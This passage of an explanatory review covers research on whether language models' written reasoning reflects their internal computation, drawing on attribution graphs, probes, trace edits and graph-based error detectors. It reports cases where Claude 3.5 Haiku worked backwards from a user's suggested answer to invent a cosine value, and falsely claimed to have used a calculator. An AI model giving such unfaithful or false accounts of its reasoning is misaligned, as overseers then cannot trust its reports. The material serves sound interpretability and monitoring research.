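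The evidence against carrying is therefore good but not conclusive, and studies that used other methods give it some support. Ameisen and colleagues point out that Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, who studied individual neurons, also found parallel rules of thumb for size and last digits. The rival account, in which models place numbers on a helix, also has separate calculations that combine at the end. These studies differ on what the separate calculations are, but none of them describes the schoolbook method.

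Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch comes from training, which did not require the model's explanation of addition to match how it adds. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but it learned to add by whatever internal method made its predictions more accurate.

The model's account is a self-explanation written after the answer, and the request for a single word left no room for a reasoning trace, so none of this is evidence against traces. A model can use a different method when it writes out the steps than it uses within a single pass. If it had written them out first here, later passes would have had the 15 and the carried 1 as input, and the final answer might have come from them.

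### A self-explanation that fits the graph

A medical example in the same paper shows that self-explanations are sometimes right. The prompt describes a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. Asked which one other symptom to check for, Haiku chose visual disturbances. Its rationale, given after the answer, was that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy disorder involving high blood pressure, and that visual disturbances are a warning sign of a severe form.

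The prompt does not contain the word "preeclampsia", but the graph for the answer contains features for preeclampsia. The patient's symptoms activate these features, which in turn activate features for visual problems. The model's later explanation also includes preeclampsia as the intermediate step.

The graph adds detail that the written rationale leaves out. Pregnancy was by far the strongest input to the preeclampsia features, followed by blood pressure, while the other symptoms contributed much less. The graph also includes features for alternative diagnoses, particularly gallbladder and bile duct disorders. None of this contradicts the rationale. Suppressing the preeclampsia features would test both explanations, because both imply that the model would then be less likely to ask about vision.

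This explanation fits and the one for addition does not, plausibly because doctors' written explanations name the diagnosis and the model also represents the diagnosis internally before reaching its answer. If so, imitating a human explanation would give a true account by coincidence. Two examples aren't enough to establish this, and Lindsey and colleagues describe the medical case as simple, with textbook symptoms and one clear candidate diagnosis.

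### A written step that the graph supports

Lindsey and colleagues also graphed steps in three reasoning traces, which are more relevant to whether written reasoning can be trusted. In one trace, Haiku found the square root of 0.64 by using the square root of 64, which is 8. The graph shows the model computing the square root of 64 at that step.

The researchers then varied the user's suggested answer in the prompt. The model wrote 8 every time and always reached the correct answer, although its working sometimes included second-guessing. If the model had been fitting its working to the suggestion, the 8 should have changed too.

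Here the text and the graph agree about the cause of a particular step. The graph covers the step described in the text, and changing the suggestion could have exposed a different cause. This agreement does not show that the rest of the trace is accurate, including the reasons for the second-guessing.

### A written step that works backwards

In another problem, Haiku had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. The user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes 4 when multiplied by 5.

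The trace gives 0.8 as the cosine of 23,423. In radians, the true value is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8, so a reader who checks the answer with a calculator still cannot tell whether the model calculated it.

In the graph, this step traces back to the user's suggested answer, 4. Features for 4 combine with features for dividing by 5 to activate a feature for 4/5 = 0.8, which promotes an 8. The features for 5 get input from both the 5 in the prompt and the model's own phrase about multiplying by 5. The model worked backward from the suggested answer to an intermediate value that would produce it.

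Lindsey and colleagues suppressed each group of features along this path in the original model. Suppressing the features for 4/5 = 0.8, or those that promote an 8, made answers beginning with 8 less likely. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. The suppressions also weakened features further along the path.

When the user suggested a different number, the model consistently produced reasoning that ended at that number. A suggestion of 3, for example, would require a cosine of 0.6. The cosine of 23,423 does not depend on what the user believes, so a model that had calculated it would have kept the same value.

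This case meets all three conditions and is the paper's clearest contradiction between a trace and a graph. Changing the suggestion requires no transcoder, so a poor replacement model couldn't explain the effect of the change. But that effect alone would show only that the suggestion mattered, as an ordinary hint test does. The graph also shows that the suggestion acted through division, at a step where the text reports a cosine.

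As in the Saturn example, a graph of the final answer could easily have failed to show this, because 0.8 was already in the text by then and 0.8 times 5 is 4.

The graph also does not show why the model used the suggestion at all. Lindsey and colleagues thought that features for flattery or for using hints might be involved, but found no such mechanism. The cause may be whatever made the model attend to the user's number, which the graph cannot show because it treats attention patterns as fixed.

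The researchers acknowledge that the example is somewhat artificial and that they had a clear guess about the result before they looked. The example shows that a graph can expose backward reasoning in a trace, but not how often models reason this way or whether researchers would spot it without knowing where to look.

### When the graph contains no path

In the remaining trace, Haiku again had to compute the cosine of 23,423, but the user suggested no answer. The model wrote that it had used a calculator. Readers can tell that this is false without a graph, because the model had no access to a calculator.

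It is harder to settle whether the model did any calculation of its own. Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of one in the graph and concluded that the model was probably guessing, though they can't rule out a computation that their method missed. The model might, for instance, have used the fact that cosines of random angles are usually far from zero. The cosine is above 0.9 or below −0.9 for about 29% of angles, and between −0.1 and 0.1 for only about 6%. A guess based on this would be better than picking digits at random, but it would not be a calculation of this particular cosine.

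A path can be missing from an attribution graph for several reasons even when the model did the computation. For example, the relevant step may be inside an error node, as happened when Haiku refused to write a program to search for passwords.

An attribution graph can also entirely omit a computation that works through attention. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in which year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. Haiku correctly chose B. In the graph, the "B" came mainly from a feature that is active on text following "(b)", and nothing showed how the model knew that 1945 was right. The researchers later found three features that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that these play a crucial role, probably by directing attention to that option. The missing path in the graph therefore did not mean that the model had picked the letter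 without considering the years.

A computation can also work by keeping a feature switched off. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. A standard graph contains only active features, so it would not show this suppression. The researchers found it by comparing prompts about the basketball player Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person named "Michael Batkin".

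A missing path is therefore weaker evidence against a calculation the more often the method misses real ones. Suppose the model is equally likely to have calculated the cosine or guessed it, and a guess never leaves a path that looks like a calculation. If graphs miss 10% of real calculations, finding no path lowers the probability of a calculation from 50% to 9%. If they miss 75%, it falls only to 43%. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure doesn't measure how often graphs miss calculations, but it gives little reason to assume that they rarely do. They also say that finding no problem in a model with this method would justify only a "very modest update" towards thinking the model safe.

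The square-root trace slightly supports the view that Haiku guessed the cosine, because it shows that the method can find a real calculation in a similar setting. But the square root of 64 is a common fact that a model could recall, while the cosine of 23,423 would need a longer procedure, perhaps with features that the transcoder never learned. A stronger reason to think Haiku guessed is that such a procedure would be very hard to complete without writing any of it down. Lindsey and colleagues describe no intervention for the cosine trace that would separate a guess from a hidden calculation, so the third condition is not met.

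### Planning a rhyme

In the next case, the graph contains something that the text does not mention and would not be expected to. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it wrote, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." They had expected the model to improvise most of the line and look for a rhyme only at the end.

The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line. There, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit". These fed into features that promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line. The plan was not in the written text, but each later pass could use attention to read the model's internal values at the line break.

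The researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and activated a feature for "green", one token at a time. This affected the final word only when they did it at the line break. A separate graph, for the word "like" in the middle of the line, showed the "rabbit" features promoting features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model chose a transition that suited "habit" instead, so the planned word influenced the wording before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

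The researchers then activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended the line with that word in 70% of cases. They may not have required the exact word, because in one of their published successes, activating "rabbit" produced a line ending in "hare". These experiments show that the model can write towards a word that researchers supply, but not that it chooses one in advance by itself. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

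The couplet contains no claim about how the model wrote it, so it doesn't meet the first condition. It omits the plan, but nobody would expect a poem to mention that. If the model had written afterwards that it chose "rabbit" only when it reached the end of the line, that would have been a causal claim, and the interventions at the line break would have contradicted it.

Lindsey and colleagues point out that the cosine trace has much the same structure. In both cases, the model represents where the text should end and chooses earlier words to fit that ending. The cosine trace is misleading because its text presents the intermediate value as the result of a calculation.

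### Planning across model sizes

A single couplet from one commercial model leaves open how common such planning is. Hanna and Ameisen looked for it in open Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters. They define latent planning, meaning planning that the model does not write down, by two causal conditions. For a planned word or concept t,

- **forward planning** requires an internal representation of t that causes the model to produce t more than one token later;
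- **backward planning** requires that the same representation also causes the model to write a context that suits t.

In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas". If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin", the model has planned forward. But the word "is" would fit any capital, so the representation of Austin probably did not cause the model to write "is", which would have been backward planning.

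These conditions are stricter than those in much of the earlier work, which counted a model as planning if researchers could predict a later word from its internal values. Hanna and Ameisen object that a model writing 0, 2, 4, 6 would pass such a test without planning. Also, researchers can often read information from a network that the network never uses.

The simplest task was choosing between "a" and "an" before a word such as "accountant". All the models were good at producing "a", which is far more common in English. The two smallest always chose it, even when "an" was correct. Larger models did better on "an", and the 14-billion-parameter model got it right more than 80% of the time.

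In another task, five dogs are present and four leave, so the model should continue "Now there" with "is" and then "1". Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out the number but still produced phrases like "there are 1 dog". This task also avoids an objection to the first one, that a model might treat "an accountant" as a single unit and so choose "an" without planning. It is much less plausible that a model treats "is 1 dog left" as a single unit.

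Hanna and Ameisen then switched off the features for the planned word, which made the models worse at choosing "an" but hardly affected "a". On examples that the models had got wrong, multiplying these features by five made the models much better at choosing "an", even those with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. The smaller models therefore seem to have part of the mechanism, but too few of the planning features are active when the models fail.

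The planning features, such as those for "accountant", must exert most of their influence through other features, including those that promote "a" or "an". When the researchers changed the planning features while holding all other features fixed, the effects became much weaker. This result counts against the simpler explanation that the "accountant" features happen to promote the token "an" directly.

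Rhyming couplets gave a different result than in Haiku. The researchers generated 985 first lines and had each model complete the couplet. The largest model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time. Its graphs showed little sign of a plan for most of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that represent being near the end caused the model to attend to the first line and retrieve the sound to rhyme with.

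Hanna and Ameisen tested for forward planning by suppressing the rhyme features at the end of a couplet's first line and activating those from another couplet. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, a fair success rate given how often they rhymed without the intervention.

To test for backward planning, the researchers checked whether the rest of the line had adapted to the new rhyme. They removed the last word from both the original line and the altered one, then had the model finish each while they steered it towards the new rhyme. The model was about equally likely to produce that rhyme from either line, so the changed words in the altered line did not prepare for the new ending any better than the original words did. Judged by the two conditions, the Qwen-3 models planned forward but showed no strong backward planning.

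The contrast with Haiku may reflect the models' abilities, but the studies also used different methods. Lindsey and colleagues presented one successful case in detail and tested further poems by activating features for whole words. Hanna and Ameisen tested many couplets using features for sounds, and their rule for identifying these features missed a fair number. They did find a few features in the larger models that promote a specific word ahead of time, such as "night" before the model writes "in the night". When they activated such features in the middle of children's stories, the models sometimes wrote a whole phrase to fit the word, and the larger models did so more often.

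Hanna and Ameisen did not study unfaithful reasoning traces, because Qwen-3 models of this size struggle with planning tasks as complex as the cosine problem. So their results cannot show whether open models also work backwards from a user's suggested answer.

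## Controlled tasks that check written reasoning against internal evidence

When a trace and an attribution graph disagree, the graph may be wrong, because its replacement model can miss features or compute the output differently from the original network. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying that network directly, on tasks simple enough that they know in advance which intermediate values a solution needs. For example, if a trace includes carrying a 1, they can look for the carry inside the network and test whether the tens digit depends on it, without using a transcoder.

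To look for a value in a model's internal vectors, researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to read the value from those vectors. If the probe works on new problems, the vectors contain the value, but the model may not be using it. Activation patching tests whether the model uses it. Researchers run the model on two problems, copy some internal vectors from the second run into the first, and check whether the first run now gives the second problem's answer. They can also train a small model from scratch, which lets them control its training data.

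### When the answer becomes readable

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave nine open models, with 3 billion to 34 billion parameters, problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Three worked examples in the prompt showed the models how to write out the steps, which here end with "B = 5, A = 1 + B, A = 1 + 5, A = 6". The researchers trained a separate probe for every token position, layer and variable, using 10,000 problems, and tested it on 2,000 others that had no calculation in common with the first set. They then calculated when each value v becomes readable:

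$$t^*(v) = \min\{\,t \;:\; \max_{l}\, \text{acc}(t, l, v) > 0.9\,\}$$

This is the first position t at which the probe for the best layer l is right more than 90% of the time. The trace begins at t = 0, so a negative t would mean the model had the value before it wrote anything.

In all nine models, the probes could read A and B on problems like this one only after the trace had begun. For Qwen2.5 7B, their best accuracy was 17.9% for A and 50.5% for B before the trace, and 100% for both during it. When a question directly stated that B = 2, the probes could read B immediately.

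Part of this result was inevitable, because a model that always writes the correct 5 must have that 5 in its vectors just before writing it. The informative part is that the probes could not reliably find the 5 much earlier, even though Qwen was right 77.8% of the time when it had to answer immediately, without written steps.

In their patching experiments, Kudo and colleagues replaced the vectors for one equation at a time, in blocks of four layers, with vectors from another problem. Replacing vectors in the trace could switch Qwen's final answer to that of the other problem, while replacing those in the question had little effect. The 5 that Qwen wrote in "A = 1 + 5" depended on the vectors at "B = 5" but hardly at all on those at "B = 2 + 3". Qwen apparently reused the written result instead of adding again, as expected if the trace works as memory.

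The patching also shows that a successful probe is not enough to establish that the model uses the value. Probes could read B about half the time while Qwen was still processing the question, but replacing the vectors at that stage hardly changed the B that it later wrote. Some other models showed a weak effect. In several of the problems that Llama 3.2 3B got wrong, the probes had read the correct value at an earlier step, but the model wrote a different one.

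Kudo and colleagues conclude that the traces faithfully reflect the models' internal computation. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that the answer depends on the trace and that the models work out each value at about the point where they write it. They deliberately did not study whether the model's state before the trace determines what the trace will contain. In the Saturn example, the colleague's remark had its effect through that earlier state. These arithmetic problems contain nothing comparable that could lead a model to write a misleading step.

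### How training can teach a model to skip its own steps

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained transformers with only three layers on short chains such as

$$2 \times 9 - 19 \;\rightarrow\; 18 - 19 \;\rightarrow\; 96$$

The first expression is the question, the second is a one-step trace, and the last number is the answer. The arithmetic is modulo 97, so numbers wrap around after 96 and −1 becomes 96. The researchers corrupted some of the training data. With probability ε<sub>1</sub> they replaced the 2 or the 9 in the question with a random number, and with probability ε<sub>2</sub> they did the same to the 18 in the trace. They always kept the answer to the original problem.

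A model can therefore predict the answer either by finishing the calculation in the trace, which Wang and colleagues call stepwise reasoning, or by working from the question and ignoring the trace, which they call skip-step reasoning. To tell which a trained model used, they replaced the number in the trace and counted how often the answer stayed the same.

With clean training data, the answer always changed, even though both methods give the right answer on such data and nothing in it favours either. Wang and colleagues think training prefers the simpler rule, since working from the trace takes one operation and working from the question takes two. When they added a third operation to the question, models kept reasoning stepwise at higher levels of noise in the traces. Models also preferred the simpler expression when it came before the question, so its position does not explain the preference.

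As the researchers added noise to the traces, models kept reasoning step by step until the noise reached a threshold, then shifted sharply towards skipping the trace. When the question is corrupted at a rate of ε<sub>1</sub> = 0.01 and the trace at ε<sub>2</sub> = 0.1, a model has an incentive to skip the trace, because answering from the question is right about 99% of the time and answering from the trace about 90%. The trace alone is corrupt 11 times as often as the question alone (0.99 × 0.1 against 0.01 × 0.9). At these settings, the model first learned to use the trace and later learned to skip it.

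In between, the model went through a phase in which it gave nearly equal probability to all 97 answers whenever the question and the trace disagreed. Wang and colleagues interpret this as an early form of self-verification. The model detected the conflict but discarded the information from both. When each has noise of 0.1, the best prediction puts most of the probability on two answers, which the model did not learn to do during training. A five-layer model showed no such rise in uncertainty, and the timing of the phases varied with the random seed, so the phases are less well established than the threshold.

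Another of their experiments tested the effect of shortcuts on chains of the form (a − b) × c → d × c → answer, modulo 38. The researchers chose cases where c is 0, 2 or 19 as the shortcut cases because the answer is then often 0. Answers depended less on the written step in these cases, and the researchers concluded that shortcuts encourage skipping. But when c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever d is, even for a model that always uses the written step. After a random change to d, such a model would keep the same answer in about 52% of the shortcut cases and about 8% of all cases, so the lower dependence alone does not show that the model skipped the step.

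### How task difficulty changes the role of the trace

Jia and Mu studied pretrained models on ordinary benchmarks, which supply correct answers but not the model's internal steps. They took written reasoning that had led to a correct answer, inserted an error in one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The table gives the share of continuations that ended in a wrong answer. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, and BIG-Bench Hard contains difficult reasoning tasks.

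| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Errors carried through more often on the benchmarks where Gemma was less accurate. Without planted errors, it answered 86.5% of the GSM8K questions correctly, 74.8% of the MMLU questions and 57.9% of the BIG-Bench Hard questions. The DeepSeek model, which learned from the outputs of a reasoning model, follows this pattern less closely. Jia and Mu suggest that its training taught it to check its work. They also kept only its longer traces.

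The comparison between benchmarks has a flaw, because the planted errors on GSM8K were wrong numbers or operators, while those on the other two were misleading statements. Jia and Mu therefore ran the missing combinations on Gemma, using multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard as the difficult task:

| Planted error | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Misleading statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

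Difficulty raised the rate for both kinds of error. In a statistical model of all the Gemma results, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of error for 0.8%. These percentages exclude variation that the statistical model did not explain. The type of error can still matter a great deal on a particular task, as the 46-point gap on multistep arithmetic shows.

The difference between benchmarks is also probably smaller than it looks. In a random sample, human readers found that 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard continuations carried the error through, compared with 44% under the study's labels. They found 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K. Comparing subjects within MMLU is cleaner because every question has the same format. The rate there ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for the subject "global facts".

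Jia and Mu describe the trace as decorative on easy tasks, a term that *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) uses for steps with minimal causal effect on the answer. But a model may rely on its trace and still recover from a planted error. In one of Jia and Mu's examples, the original trace has 5 + 3, the edited trace has 5 + 7 = 12, and the model continues with "So she has 8 apples total." The model ignored the error, but its final answer may well depend on the 8 it had just written. Models have more chance to recover this way on easy problems, so the gradient across task difficulty could partly reflect how well models repair traces rather than how much they normally use them.

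Probes on Gemma's internal vectors predicted with 86.2% accuracy whether an error would carry through. Jia and Mu then tried to change the outcome by adding a probe's learned direction to the vectors, but this had no measurable effect. A stronger version with eight directions changed the outcome in 14 of the 57 cases where the error had carried through. An earlier probe for the type of response had reached 99.9% accuracy, but this fell to 75.0% after they corrected their labels, which had partly reflected the kind of error they planted.

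### When a test changes the mechanism

*Schrödinger's CoT*, a Brown University study by Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), argues that a model's recovery from edits to its trace undermines the usual way of testing that trace. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers. For 111 + 435, the trace contains "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546. So the sum is 546." They used this format for 256 problems and changed one number at a time.

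On average, the next result followed the change only 39.3% of the time. When they changed the second 511 to 611, the model wrote 641 instead of 541 in 21.1% of cases. The usual interpretation would be that the model mostly does not use this number. Kang and colleagues dispute that inference, and their argument goes as follows:

1. Researchers edit a step to find out whether the model uses it in an ordinary run.
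2. An unchanged result shows that the model does not use it only if the model processes the edited trace in the same way as the original.
3. The model often detects the edit and turns to other information instead.
4. An unchanged result therefore does not show that the model ignores the step in an ordinary run.

Several experiments provide evidence for the third step. In the first, the researchers let the model continue freely after an edit and read 60 of the results. The model openly corrected the error in 44 of them and carried it through to the end in two. In six, it added an odd step that led back to the right answer, such as replacing 175 with 500 − 325. In the other eight, it gave the right answer despite wrong working.

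They then changed the internal vectors for the 611, one layer at a time, instead of editing the text. The model mostly wrote 641 when the change was between layers 5 and 19, and 541 when it was earlier or later. A late change probably fails because the model has already used the number. Kang and colleagues think an early change fails because later layers can still detect the problem and adjust.

To see how the model adapts, the researchers recorded its attention patterns on 20 other problems without edits and imposed them on the edited problems. The model then followed the edit 73.3% of the time, compared with 14.7% when the imposed patterns came from edited problems, so imposing patterns from other problems does not by itself produce the effect. The result suggests that the model normally attends to the number but shifts its attention away when the number looks wrong.

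However, freezing attention can itself impair the model. At the step where the trace repeats the final sum, the model followed the edit less often with either kind of frozen pattern than with free attention. Kang and colleagues also subtracted a vector associated with doubt, which raised the rate of following the edit at the second addition from 21.1% to 56.6%. But edited numbers did not, on average, produce more of this vector than unedited ones, and they call the result inconclusive.

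A simpler experiment changed the number 511, which appears twice in the trace, first as a result and then as the start of the next addition. The model followed a change to the first copy alone 9.4% of the time and a change to the second alone 21.1% of the time. When both copies changed, it followed them every time, even though the trace then contained the false equation 111 + 400 = 611. If the model were correcting errors to reach the right answer, it should not have followed that change. It seems to use the written number unless the two copies disagree.

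On this reading, the edit need not change the mechanism at all. The model could follow the same rule in every run, using the number if its copies match and other information if they don't. Editing a single copy would then make the model use other information. The criticism of single edits would still stand, because they would understate how much the model uses the number in ordinary runs, but researchers could partly fix this by changing every copy of the number together.

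The finding could also help explain why Kudo and colleagues found much stronger dependence on written arithmetic. They replaced internal vectors for whole equations, while Kang and colleagues mostly edited single numbers in the text, which a model may detect more easily. The models and problems also differ, so this explanation is only a guess.

### Whether feature perturbations have the same problem

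The general argument also applies to feature perturbations, since other parts of the network can compensate for a suppressed feature and make it look unimportant. Kang and colleagues also cite earlier work on the opposite error, where activating a normally dormant pathway makes an unimportant component look important. That risk is greater when researchers push features to large negative values.

The reaction that Kang and colleagues found may be less of a problem when researchers suppress a feature, because this leaves the text intact and introduces no contradiction for the model to detect. Later layers can still recover the missing information from the text, though. Ameisen and colleagues also often freeze attention in their tests, which prevents the model from shifting its attention in response. Their result may therefore be closer to what the feature does in an ordinary run, but it does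 not show how the model would behave if it could adapt.

Compensation affects the experiments that check an attribution graph's edges, but not the edges themselves, because the software calculates them from an undisturbed run. Models do not always compensate. In the addition case, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a wrong sum and did not recover. Researchers could measure the problem by suppressing the same features with attention frozen and with attention free. Kang and colleagues did not test transcoder features, so the size of the effect for those features is unknown.

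### What carries over to large models

The percentages in these studies will not carry over to larger models. The largest model tested has 34 billion parameters, and the ones Wang and colleagues trained are tiny. How hard a question is also depends on the model, so if the pattern Jia and Mu found holds at larger scales, answers to any fixed set of questions should depend less on the trace as models improve.

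The incentive to skip steps is more likely to carry over, because it comes from the training data, not the model's size. If the written steps in that data are less reliable than the questions, a model can predict answers better by ignoring the steps. But Wang and colleagues studied only training on example text. Today's reasoning models are also trained with reinforcement learning, which may create different incentives.

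These methods are hard to transfer to open-ended questions. For "B = 2 + 3", researchers know to train a probe for 5. A question about medicine or law may have many acceptable lines of reasoning, and a probe built for the expected one would miss the others. Even a successful probe would not show whether the model uses the information it detects. In the cosine problem, a probe could probably have detected the user's suggested answer, 4, before the trace began. That would not have shown that the suggestion shaped the reasoning, because a model has to represent the number to process the prompt.

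## Detectors trained on attribution graphs

People read the attribution graphs in the case studies one at a time, which is too slow to measure how often traces and graphs disagree. Two groups have instead trained detectors to process graphs in bulk. Both worked with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open Meta model that predates today's long reasoning traces. One detector predicts whether a written step is correct, and the other predicts whether a whole trace is faithful.

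### One graph for each written step

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) introduced Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV) in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. They suspected that when a model makes a mistake, the fault in its internal procedure changes the attribution graph in ways software can learn to recognize.

The researchers trained a transcoder with 131,072 features for each MLP in the model. The model then solved problems in writing. They split each solution into steps and built one attribution graph per step, for the forward pass at the step's last token. They pruned each graph and reduced it to a fixed list of statistics, which included the probability of the most likely next token as well as measures such as the number of remaining features, how active those features were, the share of influence from error nodes, the density of connections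 and the length of the shortest path from the prompt to the output. A gradient-boosted classifier, which combines many small decision trees, learned to predict from these statistics whether the step was correct.

The statistics don't capture what the features mean. The classifier couldn't distinguish a graph of multiplication features from a graph of features for French verbs if both had the same size, strengths and connections.

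Two of the three datasets consist of generated expressions. The arithmetic ones combine single-digit numbers, and the Boolean ones combine "True" and "False" with "and", "or" and "not". A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged each step, and a program checked whether the expression left after the step still had the right value. The researchers kept a step only if both checks agreed. For the third dataset, GSM8K, they relied on the larger model alone. They also discarded everything after the first error in a solution, because it is unclear whether a valid calculation with a wrong number should count as correct.

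### How well the statistics predict errors

Zhao and colleagues report three measures. AUROC is the chance, in percent, that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong step a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one, so random guessing scores 50. AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes what share of the flagged steps are wrong as the detector flags more steps. Random guessing gets an AUPR of roughly the percentage of steps that are wrong. The third measure is the false positive rate, the percentage of correct steps that the detector flags, when it is set to catch 95% of the errors. Lower is better for this measure. In each pair of figures below, CRV comes first and the best baseline for that measure comes second.

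| Task | Steps that are wrong | AUROC | AUPR | False positives at 95% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 92.47 / 76.45 | 28.92 / 5.59 | 37.09% / 63.33% |
| Boolean | 0.2% | 75.87 / 58.81 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 79.17% / 88.42% |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 70.17 / 62.55 | 14.3 / 10.80 | 79.61% / 86.34% |

CRV beats every baseline on every measure, by a wide margin on arithmetic. The graphs clearly contain information about errors.

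Attribution graphs do not contain enough information for a usable error detector. In 10,000 arithmetic steps, about 120 would be wrong. To catch 114 of them, CRV would also flag about 3,660 correct steps, so only one flag in 33 would be right. On GSM8K, about 7.8% of flagged steps would be wrong, compared with 6.6% of all steps. The Boolean figures are also less precise than their two decimal places imply, because a fifth of that dataset contains only about 50 wrong steps.

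Some of the baselines may be weak. Two of them are probes trained on the model's internal vectors, and on arithmetic they score about 54, barely better than guessing. Zhao and colleagues averaged the vectors over all the tokens in a step, which may blur the evidence of a single wrong digit, though a probe on the last token alone did slightly worse. On two of the three datasets, the probes did best at the embedding layer, before the model has computed anything. Kudo and colleagues, who trained a separate probe for each position and layer, could read intermediate values almost perfectly. A better probe might therefore close part of the gap.

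The timing of the graph also affects what the result means. A graph taken at the last token of "7 * 14 = 98" does not show how the model arrived at 98, because the 98 is already in the text and the forward pass is producing whatever comes next. When the researchers graphed the last token before each step, AUROC fell to 85.95 on arithmetic and 68.66 on Boolean problems, but stayed at about 70 on GSM8K. They suggest that the signs of a failed computation are most complete once the step is finished. Part of the signal could also be the model's reaction to a mistake it has just written, since Kang and colleagues found that a model can detect wrong numbers in its own trace. Such a reaction cannot be the whole explanation, because graphs taken before the step still predict errors fairly well.

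### Different tasks, different errors

A CRV classifier trained on one task mostly didn't work on the others, which suggests that mistakes in different tasks don't share a common signature. After training on arithmetic, CRV scored an AUROC of 57.04 on GSM8K, below the 62.55 of a baseline that uses only the model's output scores. After training on Boolean problems, it scored 44.37 on GSM8K, which is worse than guessing. Transfer between the two synthetic tasks was better, at 69.59 from Boolean to arithmetic and 61.58 in the other direction.

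Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different kinds of reasoning leave different patterns. A classifier trained on all three datasets did about as well as the specialized ones on arithmetic (90.51) and GSM8K (70.62), but not on Boolean problems (65.18). One detector can therefore learn several patterns, but it needs labelled examples from each kind of reasoning.

The paper's word for these patterns, "structural", may also be too strong. The researchers removed one group of statistics at a time and retrained the classifier on arithmetic. Removing the statistics on connections and paths lowered AUROC by only 1.6 points, to 90.89, while removing those on the activation and influence of individual nodes lowered it by 4.2 points. How strongly the features were active mattered more than how they were connected, so a simpler classifier might be able to use the list of active features without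 any graph.

Other researchers have extended the approach. *CodeCircuit* (2026) calculates similar statistics for each line of code a model writes and uses them to predict whether the code is correct. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) compares graphs of answers that models gave after reading retrieved documents. Across its datasets, correct answers had deeper and more densely connected graphs, while wrong answers had shallow graphs in which a few nodes dominated. This suggests some patterns do hold across datasets of the same kind. The paper's correctness labels, like those for GSM8K, came from a language model that judged the answers.

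### Repairing a calculation

The expression (7\*((5+9)+7)) equals 7 × 21, or 147. Llama first wrote, correctly, that 5 + 9 = 14. It should then have added 7, but it multiplied 7 by 14 to get 98, added 7 and answered 105.

CRV flagged the multiplication step. The statistics that most influenced the classifier pointed to an unusually active feature in the last layer, which the researchers identified as associated with multiplication. When they reran the solution up to the mistake and held only this feature at zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21, then 7 × 21 = 147.

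This is good evidence that the feature contributed to the wrong step, but it doesn't explain why the model started to multiply too early. A feature in the last layer has no later features to act through, so it affects the next token almost directly. Switching it off may only have made the word "Multiply" less likely, leaving "Add" as the most likely word. The cause of the mistake would then be whatever activated the feature in the earlier layers.

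In a second case, the model had to evaluate (−(5+(4\*9))), which is −41. It subtracted 41 from −1 and got −42. Strengthening a multiplication feature made it multiply 41 by −1 instead. Zhao and colleagues call these interventions exploratory. Two successes can't show how often such repairs would work, or how often the same change would make a correct solution wrong.

The first case also shows the difference between a correct step and a faithful one. According to the trace, the model multiplied 7 by 14, and the graph contains a strong multiplication feature. This step is wrong, but the two explanations agree, so there is no sign that it is unfaithful.

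### A comparison with reading the text

None of CRV's ten baselines reads the written step. Five use the model's output scores and five use its internal vectors.

A text reader would have an unfair advantage in this test, because text readers supplied the labels. Llama 3.3 70B would get a perfect score on GSM8K, where its verdicts are the labels, and on the synthetic tasks, where the researchers kept only the steps on which it agreed with the program. It had also seen the correct final answer to each problem. CRV's scores therefore measure how well graph statistics can recover a verdict that another model reached by reading.

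That is enough to answer Zhao and colleagues' main question, which was whether the graphs contain a signal of errors at all. They describe CRV as a scientific instrument, not a practical checker. But the experiment can't show that a graph reveals errors a careful reader would miss. To test that, researchers would need labels from a third source and a comparison of CRV, a text reader and both combined on the same steps.

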